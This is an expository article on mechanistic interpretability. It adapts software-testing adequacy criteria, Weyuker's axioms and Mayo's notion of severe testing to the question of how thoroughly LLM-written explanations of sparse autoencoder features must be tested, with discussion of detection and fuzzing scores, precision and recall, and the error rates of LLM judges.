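# Adequacy criteria for adversarially testing natural-language explanations of model features

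## Features, their explanations and the scores in use

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, based on the numbers they compute internally. A language model computes an enormous quantity of these numbers as it processes a text, and a number by itself means nothing to a person. Researchers therefore attach short descriptions to them, such as "names of months", and since 2023 they have used other language models to write hundreds of thousands of these descriptions. Many of the descriptions are partly wrong, which raises the question of how hard someone must try to refute one before failing to do so is good evidence that it is right.

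Software engineers use adequacy criteria to decide whether a set of tests is thorough enough for its result to count. Few interpretability papers use this vocabulary, so applying it to descriptions of model internals is partly adaptation rather than established result. This section begins with what the descriptions describe and how researchers currently grade them.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

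A feature is a single number that a model computes on the way to its output, high on some inputs and zero or low on most. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) allows any scalar function of the network's input to be a feature. The simplest example is the activation of one neuron at one token (a word or a piece of a word).

Neurons make awkward subjects, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the internal states of the model under study. Its encoder turns an internal state $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, and its decoder tries to rebuild the state as $\hat{h} = b + Dz$. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a common training objective as

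$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - b - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)\right].$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises a $z$ that is not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. After training, each entry of $z$ is a feature. An autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B model can have 131,000 features, with a few dozen nonzero at any one token.

Nothing in that objective mentions meaning. An entry can earn its place by helping the reconstruction while firing on an assortment of texts that no short phrase covers. Lamsiyah and colleagues accordingly treat a feature description as a hypothesis. The hypotheses at issue here, called explanations from now on, are short texts that say which inputs make a feature active. (Some features are easier to describe by what they make the model write next, which is a different claim and needs different tests.)

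### How a language model writes an explanation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the method in May 2023 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. They ran GPT-2 XL over about 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, picked the five excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly, and asked GPT-4 what those had in common. OpenAI's summary under the same title gives the total as 307,200 neurons.

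Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted the recipe to sparse autoencoders in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025). They record every feature over ten million tokens of text and choose 40 activating texts of 32 tokens each, meaning texts on which the feature's activation exceeds a stated threshold (here zero). They put brackets around the active tokens, list the activation strengths underneath, and ask Llama 3.1 70B for a short description. A worked example in the prompt brackets "over the moon" and "till the cows come home" and describes them as common idioms with a positive sentiment.

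The choice of the 40 texts matters a good deal, and neither the strongest texts nor a sample from the feature's whole range is a safe default. For one feature, the strongest texts led the model to write an explanation that was too narrow, about buffers as things that separate or protect. The wider sample led it to add "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and this explanation scored better. But for another feature, the strongest texts produced a serviceable explanation about food and leftovers, while the wider sample produced a vague sentence about prepositions and possession that scored barely above chance.

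Suppose a feature fires on the names of months and weekdays inside dates, in English and in French, as in "14 June 1998", "le 3 mars" and "Tuesday the 14th". If its strongest activations all fall on full dates with a month in them, a model that sees only those will explain the feature as "names of months". That explanation is too narrow because it leaves out weekdays, and too broad because it includes months mentioned outside dates.

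A too-broad counterexample is a text that fits the explanation but does not activate the feature. One example is "June Carter", a singer's name that contains the name of a month. "Tuesday the 14th" is a too-narrow counterexample, because it activates the feature but contains no month. A strict reader may object that "June" in "June Carter" names a person and so does not fit the explanation. "June is the wettest month" is a less disputable too-broad counterexample, since it names a month but gives no date.

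### Simulation, detection and the fuzzing score

The three most common scores all require a judge, which can be a person but is nearly always a language model, to decide whether a text fits an explanation.

In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced, the judge reads the explanation and a text and predicts how strongly the feature fires at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted activations $\hat{a}_t$ and real ones $a_t$, over the tokens of all the texts pooled together:

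$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}.$$

A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the feature's activation, and 0 means that the two have no linear relation. Scale doesn't affect the score, so a judge that predicts 10 wherever the true activation is 3, and 0 wherever it is 0, still scores 1. For the invented feature, a judge given the explanation "names of months" predicts a high activation on "June" in "14 June 1998" and zero on the text around it, and so scores very well. OpenAI found that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

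Simulation is slow because the judge has to produce a number for every token. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described two cheaper scores, detection and fuzzing, in a blog post, and Paulo and colleagues developed them further. They estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B as the judge costs about $3,600 with simulation, $588 with detection and $676 with fuzzing.

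Detection treats the explanation as a classifier of whole texts. The judge sees the explanation and five texts in random order, and answers 1 or 0 for each. In one of the worked examples, where the explanation concerns positions in American football, a line about the tight end Rob Gronkowski gets a 1 and a line about month names in *The Lord of the Rings* gets a 0. Paulo and colleagues test each feature on 100 activating texts, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 silent ones. A common summary is balanced accuracy, which Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes as

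$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Pr[\text{yes} \mid \text{activating}] + \Pr[\text{no} \mid \text{silent}]\right).$$

Coin-flipping earns 0.5.

The fuzzing score works on words instead of whole texts. Some words in each text are marked, and the judge decides whether every marked word fits the explanation. The right answer is yes if "June" is marked in "14 June 1998" and no if "the" is marked elsewhere in the same sentence. EleutherAI took the name from software testing, where fuzzing is a long automated search that feeds a program generated inputs until something fails. The score uses a fixed set of a few dozen items and involves no search.

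Detection and fuzzing scores can differ widely for the same explanation. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose explanation begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The explanation scores 0.90 on fuzzing, because the judge easily recognises a marked "is", but 0.43 on detection, because almost any sentence might contain such a verb.

These methods are still standard in 2026. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) calls scores of this family the dominant means of assessing autoencoder features. Chen reports that Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, stores fuzzing runs from a descendant of EleutherAI's 2024 code, and shows that a rule that doesn't use the explanation can solve most of the items in those runs. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* calls SAEBench, which uses detection, the de facto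 standard test suite for sparse autoencoders. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses detection, with two open models writing explanations and testing each other's.

Some papers score explanations differently. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the judge sorts documents into bins by how strongly the feature should fire. *ScopeSAE* (2026) has GPT-4o grade the top-activating texts against a rubric instead of making predictions.

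A score's popularity is a poor guide to its reliability. Van der Ben and colleagues rescored the same features under small changes of procedure and measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they only reworded the explanations, detection, which they call the most stable of the metrics they tried, reached 0.82 and 0.93 on their two models, while fuzzing reached only 0.24 and 0.27. When they drew a fresh random set of activating texts, detection fell to 0.18 and 0.07.

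### Precision and recall

Two older quantities separate the two ways in which "names of months" goes wrong. Let $E$ be the set of test texts that fit the explanation and $A$ the set that activate the feature. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|A|}.$$

Too-broad counterexamples lower precision and too-narrow ones lower recall. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that fires on pets, and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" has perfect recall and a precision of 0.5, because three of the six animals leave the neuron silent. "Dog" has perfect precision and a recall of 0.67. A researcher who looks at recall alone cannot tell "animal" from "pet", and recall is all that anyone measures by checking only the top-activating examples. (Several other common scores barely react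 when someone tampers with the concept labels.)

The literature is inconsistent about what counts as the truth, so its error terms are easy to confuse. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treats the explanation as a prediction and the feature as the truth. "June Carter" is then a false positive, because the explanation predicted activation and the feature did not activate. Purity, another of the metrics that van der Ben and colleagues test, treats the judge's label as the truth and measures how well high activation picks out the texts with that label. Under purity, the same text is a false negative, and precision and recall are swapped.

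| Text | Explanation predicts feature (Huang and colleagues) | Feature predicts label (purity) |
|---|---|---|
| Too-broad counterexample: "June Carter" | False positive | False negative |
| Too-narrow counterexample: "Tuesday the 14th" | False negative | False positive |

The words "too broad" and "too narrow" mean the same thing under either convention, so they are the safer ones to use.

Huang and colleagues also measured precision and recall on real explanations, using 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8, among the highest in the 2023 release. To estimate precision, they asked GPT-3.5 for phrases that fit each explanation and put those phrases into sentences. For recall, they searched a large corpus for texts on which the neuron fired. Mean precision was 0.64 and mean recall was 0.50. Within this top group, the simulation score had a correlation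 of −0.1 with their combined measure of the two, so a higher score did not indicate a better explanation. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

### Why a handful of texts misses both counterexamples

The months feature shows how a poor explanation can get a high score. In an invented set of 100,000 texts, 300 contain a date with a month and 100 contain a date with only a weekday, and both kinds activate the feature. Another 200 mention a month outside any date and do not activate it. The explanation "names of months" then has a precision of 300/500, or 0.60, and a recall of 300/400, or 0.75.

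The method Bills and colleagues used for neurons would score it on five top-activating texts and five random ones. The top five are all full dates with months, by assumption. A random text is a counterexample of either kind with probability 0.003, so the probability that none of the five random texts is a counterexample is $0.997^5$, about 98.5%. In that case the judge sees five dates with months and five irrelevant texts, and the correlation is close to 1. Huang and colleagues make the same argument about a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". That explanation has a precision of 0.50 but will usually get a perfect score.

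Detection is better at exposing one kind of error, activating texts that the explanation leaves out. In a sample of 100 activating texts from across the whole activation range, about 25 will have a weekday and no month, such as "Tuesday the 14th". The judge rejects those, and balanced accuracy drops to roughly 0.87.

Random sampling rarely reveals that an explanation is too broad. A sample of 100 random texts on which the feature is silent has only about an 18% chance of including a stray month name, as in "June Carter", and one such text lowers balanced accuracy by just half a percentage point. Drawing more random texts does not help, because the judge is wrong on only 0.2% of all silent texts. If the feature did not also respond to weekdays, breadth would be the explanation's only fault, and balanced accuracy would settle at 0.999 even though two in five of the texts that fit the explanation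 would not activate the feature. EleutherAI made the general point in 2024, calling random counterexamples a weak signal for precision. This is a serious limitation because Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, find that automatic explanations tend to be overly broad.

The fuzzing score is even weaker against this kind of error. EleutherAI's original version drew all its items from activating texts, so "June Carter" could appear only in an excerpt that also contained a date. Later versions also mark words in silent texts. But in the items that Chen rebuilt from the current code of Paulo and colleagues, every silent text has at least two marked tokens, and under their published prompt, the judge should accept a text only if every marked token fits. If "June" and "guitar" are marked, the judge rejects the text because of "guitar",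 and the explanation gets credit for a correct answer.

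## Passing a test suite and testing enough

The wrong explanation "names of months" nearly always passes a test on five top-activating and five random texts, even if the scoring is faultless, because those are the wrong ten texts to try. The test's verdict is only about whether the explanation agreed with the feature on the texts tried. An adequacy criterion is needed to judge whether those texts were good enough for the agreement to mean anything.

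### Tests, verdicts and pass rules

A test of an explanation needs a text $x$, a judge's answer $e(x)$ and a measurement $a(x)$. The answer $e(x)$ is 1 if the judge decides that $x$ fits the explanation and 0 otherwise, and $a(x)$ is 1 if $x$ activates the feature and 0 otherwise. The explanation passes the test when $e(x) = a(x)$. In lecture slides on software testing, Pezzè and Young (2007) define a test case to include the inputs, the execution conditions and the pass/fail criterion. For an explanation, that means fixing the activation threshold and the judge's instructions before looking at any results.

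A suite $T$ is a set of such texts, and a pass rule turns the separate results into one verdict. The strictest rule fails an explanation on a single counterexample. A looser rule tolerates some rate of error $\varepsilon$ and passes the explanation if

$$\frac{|\{x \in T : e(x) \neq a(x)\}|}{|T|} \leq \varepsilon.$$

The looser rule is often more sensible, since a short phrase seldom matches a feature exactly. But a tolerated error rate means little without a specified population of texts. In the invented set of 100,000 texts, the explanation "names of months" is wrong on 0.3% of all texts, 25% of the activating texts and 40% of the texts that mention a month. With a tolerance of 5%, it passes on the first population and fails on the other two.

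The two pass rules also differ in what can be concluded from a failure. Under the strict rule, "June is the wettest month" refutes "names of months" however poor the rest of the suite is, so only a pass depends on having an adequate suite. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, Bougé (1985) takes this asymmetry to be general. He takes Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence as a reason for testing theory to concentrate on success. Under a tolerated rate, a failure depends on an adequate suite too, because an explanation that is right about 99.7% of ordinary texts will still fail on twenty hand-picked sentences about the weather in June.

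### The explanation takes the place of the program

*Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) distinguishes the program, the specification it should meet, the tests, and the oracle, the procedure that decides whether the program passed a test. The specification is an ideal that represents the true requirements and alone determines correctness, whereas a written requirements document can contain mistakes.

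An explanation looks a lot like a specification. It is a short text about what a feature responds to, and it is tempting to treat the feature as a program that ought to live up to it. Then the feature's silence on "June is the wettest month" would be a bug, and someone should repair the feature. But nobody asked this feature to detect months. Training produced it, and the researcher wants to know what it does. The feature's measured behaviour is therefore the standard, and the explanation is the thing that can be wrong. A failed test calls for a new explanation. (If an engineer builds a month detector on purpose and wants to know whether it works, the roles are the other way round.)

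| Software testing | Testing an explanation |
|---|---|
| Program | The explanation, as a judge applies it |
| Specification | The feature's measured behaviour at a stated threshold |
| Test | A text |
| Oracle | A comparison of the judge's answer with the activation |
| Response to a failure | Rewrite the explanation |

This mapping is an adaptation, because Staats and colleagues write only about software, and it is inexact in one place. A computer can run a program directly, but an explanation yields no predictions until a judge reads it. In software, the uncertainty lies in the oracle, which approximates a true specification that is usually unavailable. Staats and colleagues call an oracle complete if it passes every correct run and sound if every run it passes is correct, and they note that real oracles are rarely sound. With a feature, anyone with access to the model can measure the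 activation on any text, so the uncertainty lies mainly in the judge. Suppose the feature does not activate on "June is the wettest month". If the judge wrongly decides that this text does not fit the explanation "names of months", the explanation passes a test that it should have failed. Staats and colleagues also show that comparisons between adequacy criteria for software hold only if the oracle stays constant. By the same reasoning, two suites of texts are comparable only under the same judge.

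The mapping also helps with choosing texts. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey of two decades of research by Zhu, Hall and May, sorts criteria by the information they use. Some derive what to test from the program, some from the specification, and some only from the range of permitted inputs, as random testing does. For explanations, these correspond to choosing texts by the wording of the explanation, by the activations of the feature, or by neither. A text that fits the explanation can only show that the explanation is too broad, and a text that activates the feature can only show that the explanation is too narrow. A suite chosen only by wording or only by activations therefore misses one of the two kinds of error. Random texts can reveal both kinds but seldom do, as the months example showed.

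### Goodenough and Gerhart's ideal criterion

The theory of adequacy began with Goodenough and Gerhart's *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975). According to Zhu and colleagues, the paper defines an adequacy criterion as a statement of which properties of a program a test must exercise to be thorough, and it counts a test as thorough if its success implies that the program has no errors. This is a very strong demand, since the criterion must guarantee that a program that passes is correct.

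Goodenough and Gerhart broke the demand into two properties, which Bougé writes out in logic. Let $D$ be the set of all possible inputs, let $\mathrm{OK}(d)$ mean that the program is right on input $d$, and let $\mathrm{pass}(T)$ mean that it is right on every input in $T$. Write $C(T)$ if the suite $T$ meets the criterion. The criterion is reliable if all the suites that meet it give the same verdict:

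$$\forall\, T_1, T_2 \subseteq D:\quad C(T_1) \wedge C(T_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \big(\mathrm{pass}(T_1) \Leftrightarrow \mathrm{pass}(T_2)\big).$$

It is valid if, whenever the program has an error, at least one suite that meets the criterion fails:

$$\forall\, d \in D:\quad \neg\mathrm{OK}(d) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, T \subseteq D:\; C(T) \wedge \neg\mathrm{pass}(T).$$

If a criterion is both reliable and valid, one passing suite that meets it proves the program correct. Suppose a suite meets the criterion and passes, but the program has an error. Validity implies that some other suite meets the criterion and fails. This is a contradiction, because reliability implies that the two suites both pass or both fail.

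The definitions carry over to explanations if $\mathrm{OK}(x)$ means $e(x) = a(x)$. The criterion "five full dates, each with a month" is reliable because the explanation "names of months" passes every suite that meets it. The criterion is not valid, because the explanation is wrong and no such suite can reveal the error. "Any ten texts" is valid because some sets of ten include "Tuesday the 14th", which reveals the error, but it is unreliable because most sets don't include it.

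Weyuker and Ostrand observed in 1980 that, for any given program, every criterion is either reliable or valid, so having just one of the properties is no achievement. If a criterion is not valid, the program has an error but every suite that meets the criterion passes. Those suites therefore all agree, which makes the criterion reliable.

It is hard for a criterion to be both reliable and valid. If an explanation is wrong, every suite that meets such a criterion must contain a counterexample. The criterion "ten texts that name a month outside a date" would work for the explanation "names of months", but only someone who already suspected the error would write it. It also stops working once the researcher changes the explanation to "names of months inside dates", which passes every suite of ten such texts but is still wrong about weekdays.

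Testing every possible input satisfies both demands trivially. Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion short of this satisfies them for programs in general. For explanations, the more immediate obstacle is the number of inputs. A language model's inputs have limited length and a finite vocabulary, so a complete suite exists, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{160}$ different texts of 32 tokens. If a suite omits even one text, it cannot rule out a feature that matches the explanation on every text except that one.

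Anyone who generalises from a finite suite therefore relies on some prior assumption about the inputs. Bougé describes a common one, the uniformity hypothesis. The tester divides the inputs into groups and assumes that a program which is right on one member of a group is right on all of them. For the months feature, a tester might assume that all English dates with a month behave alike, and so test only one. The assumption is plausible but can easily be false. The GPT-2 XL neuron fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", though almost anyone would have put the two words in the same group.

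Evidence from interpretability suggests that reliability is missing in practice too. Van der Ben and colleagues found that detection scores lose most of their consistency when the activating texts are drawn afresh. This is the closest case, although it concerns scores and not pass-or-fail verdicts. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a more drastic result for a different kind of claim, about which parts of a network produce a behaviour. Defensible analyses of one model on one task led to different claims in 73% of pairs, against a limit of 20% set in advance. The most frequent claim (41%) was that the early layers produce the behaviour, and the next (28%) was that the late layers do.

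After Howden's result, software researchers gave up on ideal criteria and looked for usable approximations. Zhu and colleagues define these in two forms, both of which take a program, a specification and a test suite. A stopping rule returns true or false, while a measurement returns a degree between 0 and 1, such as the percentage of the program's statements that the tests execute. Any measurement becomes a stopping rule once someone picks a minimum degree. Zhu and colleagues concede that it remains unclear exactly how a given criterion relates to the correctness of software that passes it. Pezzè and Young compare practical criteria to building codes, since failing the code is a good reason to avoid a house, but meeting it is not enough reason to buy one. They conclude that these are really criteria of inadequacy, and we should expect no more from them when testing explanations.

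### Weyuker's axioms, applied to explanations

If no usable criterion can be ideal, we can still ask what properties a reasonable one must have. Elaine Weyuker proposed a set of axioms for this in 1986 and later extended it to eleven. She wrote them for programs, so judging whether they hold for explanations means adapting them.

The applicability axiom requires every program to have an adequate test suite. *An Applicable Family of Data Flow Testing Criteria* (Frankl and Weyuker, 1988) points out that most criteria based on paths through a program violate the axiom, because some programs contain paths that no input can trigger. A criterion for explanations can violate the axiom in the same way. Suppose a criterion requires activating texts with a month inside a date and activating texts with a month outside one. No suite for the months feature can meet it, because the feature never activates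 on a text with a month but no date. The axiom should hold for explanations, but a researcher who cannot find a required text may have trouble telling whether none exists or she has not looked hard enough.

Non-exhaustive applicability requires that at least one program have an adequate test suite that omits some inputs. This requirement clearly applies to explanations too, since no suite could include all $10^{160}$ short texts.

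The central axiom is monotonicity, which means that adding tests to an adequate suite cannot make it inadequate. Any checklist satisfies this axiom, but a criterion that requires a proportion does not. If half of the texts in a suite must activate the feature, adding one text that doesn't activate it makes an adequate suite inadequate, even though the suite now tests strictly more. Requiring minimum numbers instead, such as 100 texts that activate the feature and 100 that don't, fixes this.

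Monotonicity is also why an adequacy criterion must not depend on whether the tests pass. Mutation adequacy, an early criterion for programs, originally counted a suite as adequate only if the program passed it. Zhu and colleagues describe how this conflicts with monotonicity. A program can pass an adequate suite and then fail an added test, and the larger suite would then no longer be adequate. Weyuker recommended dropping the requirement that the program pass. The same problem arises if a researcher calls ten texts adequate because the explanation "names of months" passed on all of them. Adding "June is the wettest month" makes the explanation fail, but it improves the suite. Detection and simulation scores make this confusion easy because a single number reflects both how well the explanation did and, implicitly, how hard the texts were.

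The fourth axiom makes the empty suite inadequate for every program. It is necessary because any explanation passes an empty suite under the strict rule, since the suite contains no counterexamples. For explanations, the axiom is too weak, because a suite can show that an explanation is too broad only if it contains a text that fits the explanation, and that it is too narrow only if it contains a text that activates the feature. A sensible extension would make a suite inadequate unless it contains both kinds of text.

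These four axioms are too easy to satisfy. A criterion that requires only at least one text that fits the explanation and at least one that activates the feature satisfies all of them, including the stronger version of the fourth, as long as such texts exist. Under this criterion, the single text "14 June 1998" would be an adequate suite. Hamlet, and separately Zweben and Gourlay, objected in 1989 that Weyuker's axioms fail to distinguish most of the criteria in use.

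Weyuker's remaining axioms are more specific, and one of them should not carry over to explanations. Under that axiom, two programs can compute the same function and still need different tests. This is reasonable for software, because different code can go wrong in different places. But "names of months" and "what the twelve parts of the year are called" fit exactly the same texts. Every counterexample to one is a counterexample to the other, so a suite that is adequate for one should be adequate for both, and a judge that treats the two wordings differently is making an error. Rewording an explanation is more like renaming the variables in a program, which must leave adequacy unchanged under another of Weyuker's axioms.

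Two programs with the same structure but different constants can need different tests. Likewise, the explanations "names of months" and "names of rivers" have the same form but need different texts. Under the complexity axiom, for every $n$ there is a program that needs exactly $n$ tests. This carries over to explanations that list $n$ unrelated words, provided that the criterion requires a text for each word. The statement coverage axiom requires an adequate suite to execute every statement that can be executed. The nearest counterpart for explanations is to require that the texts exercise every part of the explanation.

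Two axioms state that adequate tests of a whole program may be inadequate for one of its components, and that adequate tests of the components may be inadequate for the whole. Rosenblum (1997), in *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software*, finds these true but of limited use, partly because they only state that such cases exist. He replaces them with definitions tied to a particular use. A suite can be adequate for a component in general but inadequate for the program that uses it, because the suite may test a piece of code with inputs that this program never supplies, and the reverse can also happen. These definitions transfer well to explanations. A suite of English news articles with a handful of French dates might be adequate for a general claim about the months feature, but it would be a poor basis for using the explanation on French hospital letters, where nearly every date looks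 like "le 3 mars". A suite of hospital letters would serve that purpose but provide little evidence about English.

For criteria that give degrees, Zhu and Hall proposed a separate set of axioms. As Zhu and colleagues set them out, the empty suite has degree 0, the exhaustive suite has degree 1, and a larger suite never has a lower degree than a smaller one inside it. The degrees of a growing sequence of suites must also converge to the degree of their union. The last axiom is a law of diminishing returns. If $M$ is the degree and $U \subseteq V$, then for any suite $T$

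$$M(T \cup U) - M(U) \;\geq\; M(T \cup V) - M(V).$$

Suppose the degree is the share of the twelve months that appear in the suite. "14 June 1998" adds one twelfth to an empty suite and nothing to a suite that already mentions June, as the law requires. But some reasonable measures for explanations violate the law. A researcher may want contrasting pairs, such as "14 June 1998" with "June is the wettest month", and give credit for June only when both are present. Either text then adds nothing to an empty suite, but adds one twelfth to a suite that contains the other. The law suits criteria that count separate cases, but it is doubtful as a general requirement for explanations.

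Zhu and colleagues also report a theorem implying that few existing adequacy criteria can be converted into one another. A degree of 0.9 on one criterion therefore has no fixed equivalent on most others, and a report that a suite is "90% adequate" is meaningless unless it names the criterion.

### Severity

Philosophers of science also ask when a claim has been tested enough, and interpretability researchers already accept part of their answer. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), for instance, includes falsifiability in its definition of the field. But falsifiability only requires that some possible observation would refute a claim. The explanation "names of months" is falsifiable even if nobody ever tests the feature on a month outside a date.

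Karl Popper used the word "severity" for what is missing, and held that a passed test corroborates a claim only if the test was severe. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has since developed the idea for statistics. The minimal requirement, according to Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, the abstract of a talk, is that a conjecture has not passed a severe test if little or nothing was done that would have refuted it. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, a journal article with the same main title, gives two conditions for data to support a hypothesis $H$:

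- (S1) $H$ agrees with the data.
- (S2) If $H$ were false, it would very probably not have passed so well.

S1 corresponds to the verdict, and S2 states the adequacy question in terms of probability. The ten texts at the start of this section satisfy S1 for "names of months" but fail S2 badly, because that false explanation nearly always passes them.

S2 concerns the test, not the tester's attitude. Mayo rejects the reading of Popper on which a sincere attempt to find flaws is enough. A researcher who carefully read 200 random texts, hoping to find an error in the explanation "names of months", would still have about a 55% chance of finding none. Severity also differs from probability, since someone may have good reason to expect a months feature before running any test on this model, perhaps because similar models have one.

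Many Bayesian statisticians reject S2. They measure evidence with the Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival. They argue that once the data are collected, nothing else about the test matters. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2023) try to combine this view with a Bayesian notion of severity, and Mayo answers them at length.

For a fixed suite, the two camps disagree less than the dispute suggests. If every text is a full date with a month, "names of months" and "names of months inside dates" predict the same activations. The Bayes factor between them is 1, so a Bayesian also concludes that the suite cannot distinguish them. But the same dates overwhelmingly favour "names of months" over a poor rival such as "names of fruit". Mayo criticises an example from van Dongen and colleagues on these grounds. A single white swan refutes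 "all swans are black" and so gives an infinite Bayes factor to "90% of swans are white", although it does almost nothing to rule out other percentages, such as 30% or 60%. Random texts on which the feature is silent mislead in a similar way, because they show that an explanation beats absurd alternatives when the important ones are those that nearly match it.

The camps really do part over selection. Suppose that a language model writes fifty explanations for a feature, and the researcher reports the one that agrees with all ten test texts. Its Bayes factor against a given rival is the same as if nobody had written the other forty-nine. Mayo would count the result as much weaker evidence, because a search of that size may well turn up an explanation that passes whether or not it is true. Her position is the more useful one here, since generating many candidates and keeping the best scorer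 is an easy thing to do with a language model. Rubin (2025), who treats Popper's severity and Mayo's as distinct notions, adds that a procedure which lets researchers depart from their plan after seeing the sample has an unknown error rate, so its severity in Mayo's sense suffers by an unknown amount. Swapping out test texts after seeing the activations would be a departure of that kind. (Putting numbers on this takes statistics that allow for the search.)

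*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) applies Mayo's requirement to interpretability research on mechanisms, the steps by which a network produces a behaviour. It urges researchers to ask how likely their method is to reveal that a supposed mechanism is absent, and suggests trying the method on a system whose design is already known to see whether it can reject a false hypothesis. Researchers could test a suite of texts in a similar way by running it on explanations they know to be false, including some that are only slightly false, and counting how many pass.

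## The judge that decides whether a text fits an explanation

Counting how many false explanations pass a suite requires a judge to decide whether each text fits each explanation. The judge's mistakes directly affect every score. Software testers call a similar difficulty the oracle problem.

### The oracle problem

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, illustrates the problem of judging whether an output is correct with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. A tester runs it on 1900 and gets "false". To know whether this is correct, the tester must already know that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. That rule is easy to look up, but for most real programs nobody knows the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort.

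A researcher can measure a feature's activation on a text, but no instrument measures whether the text fits an explanation such as "names of months". Two careful people could disagree about whether "Sept.", "Theresa May", or "Ramadan" (a month in the Islamic calendar) fits, without either making a mistake.

Software engineers may also disagree about a program's correct behaviour, so *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that a program has a single true oracle. Its practical solution is to let the author of a code change decide. That works less well for an explanation, because its author is usually a language model that produced one sentence and may interpret it differently when asked again. The researcher has to settle the doubtful cases in the judge's instructions, which then become part of what the explanation means.

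Mughal and Bilal also distinguish the mechanism that produces a verdict from the source of its authority, which is whatever one would cite to defend the verdict. "LLM as a judge" names only a mechanism. If a judge accepts "14 June 1998" as fitting "names of months", one can defend the verdict by citing the wording, but if it accepts the same text as fitting "language with an official feel", one can cite little except the judge's own associations. The same judge can therefore deserve more trust on one explanation than on another.

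### Small error rates and rare features

Even a judge that is nearly always right can make an explanation's measured precision far too low if the feature is rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 1 passage in 1,000 and its explanation fits exactly those passages. The judge accepts all of them but also wrongly accepts 1% of the rest. In 100,000 passages, it accepts the 100 that fit and 999 that don't. Measured precision is then 100/1,099, or about 9%, when the true value is 100%.

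In general, let $\theta$ be the share of passages that fit, $s$ the share of fitting passages that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of the others that the judge accepts by mistake. For a perfect explanation,

$$\text{measured precision} = \frac{s\theta}{s\theta + f(1-\theta)}.$$

With $s = 1$ and $\theta = 0.001$, measured precision reaches 90% only if the judge wrongly accepts no more than about one passage in 9,000. Balanced accuracy does not reveal this problem, since the judge in the example scores 0.995 on it. A researcher who saw only the 9% measured precision would conclude that a perfect explanation was far too broad and would rewrite it.

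Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same effect at Pinterest, where a language model estimates how often users see forbidden content. If 0.1% of views are violations, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detected violations false. They therefore design their prompts first to limit false positives and second to find every violation.

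If the error rates are known, a formula due to Rogan and Gladen can remove the bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the fact that the judge accepts a share $p = s\theta + f(1-\theta)$ of all passages. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{s - f}.$$

In the example, the correction gives $(0.01099 - 0.01)/(1 - 0.01) = 0.001$, which is the correct share. Dobi and colleagues recommend the correction when $f$ is more than about a tenth of the measured share, and here $f$ is more than nine tenths of it.

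However, the researcher must estimate $f$ from texts that people have labelled. With 1,000 labelled passages that do not fit, the standard error of $f$ is about 0.003, three times the quantity the researcher wants to know. Reducing it to 0.0001 would take almost a million labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also points out that if the judge is poor, $s - f$ is small, and dividing by it magnifies every error.

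It usually takes less work to have a more careful judge reread the 1,099 accepted passages. If the second judge wrongly accepts 1% of the 999 mistakes, about ten remain, and measured precision rises to 91%. This assumes that the two judges err independently. If both mistake the verb in "they march at dawn" for the month, the passage stays accepted.

### Vague wording and disagreement between judges

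So far the example has assumed that every passage either fits or doesn't. When the wording is vague, there may be no fact for the judge to get wrong, and the best available evidence is how far judges agree. A common measure is Cohen's kappa,

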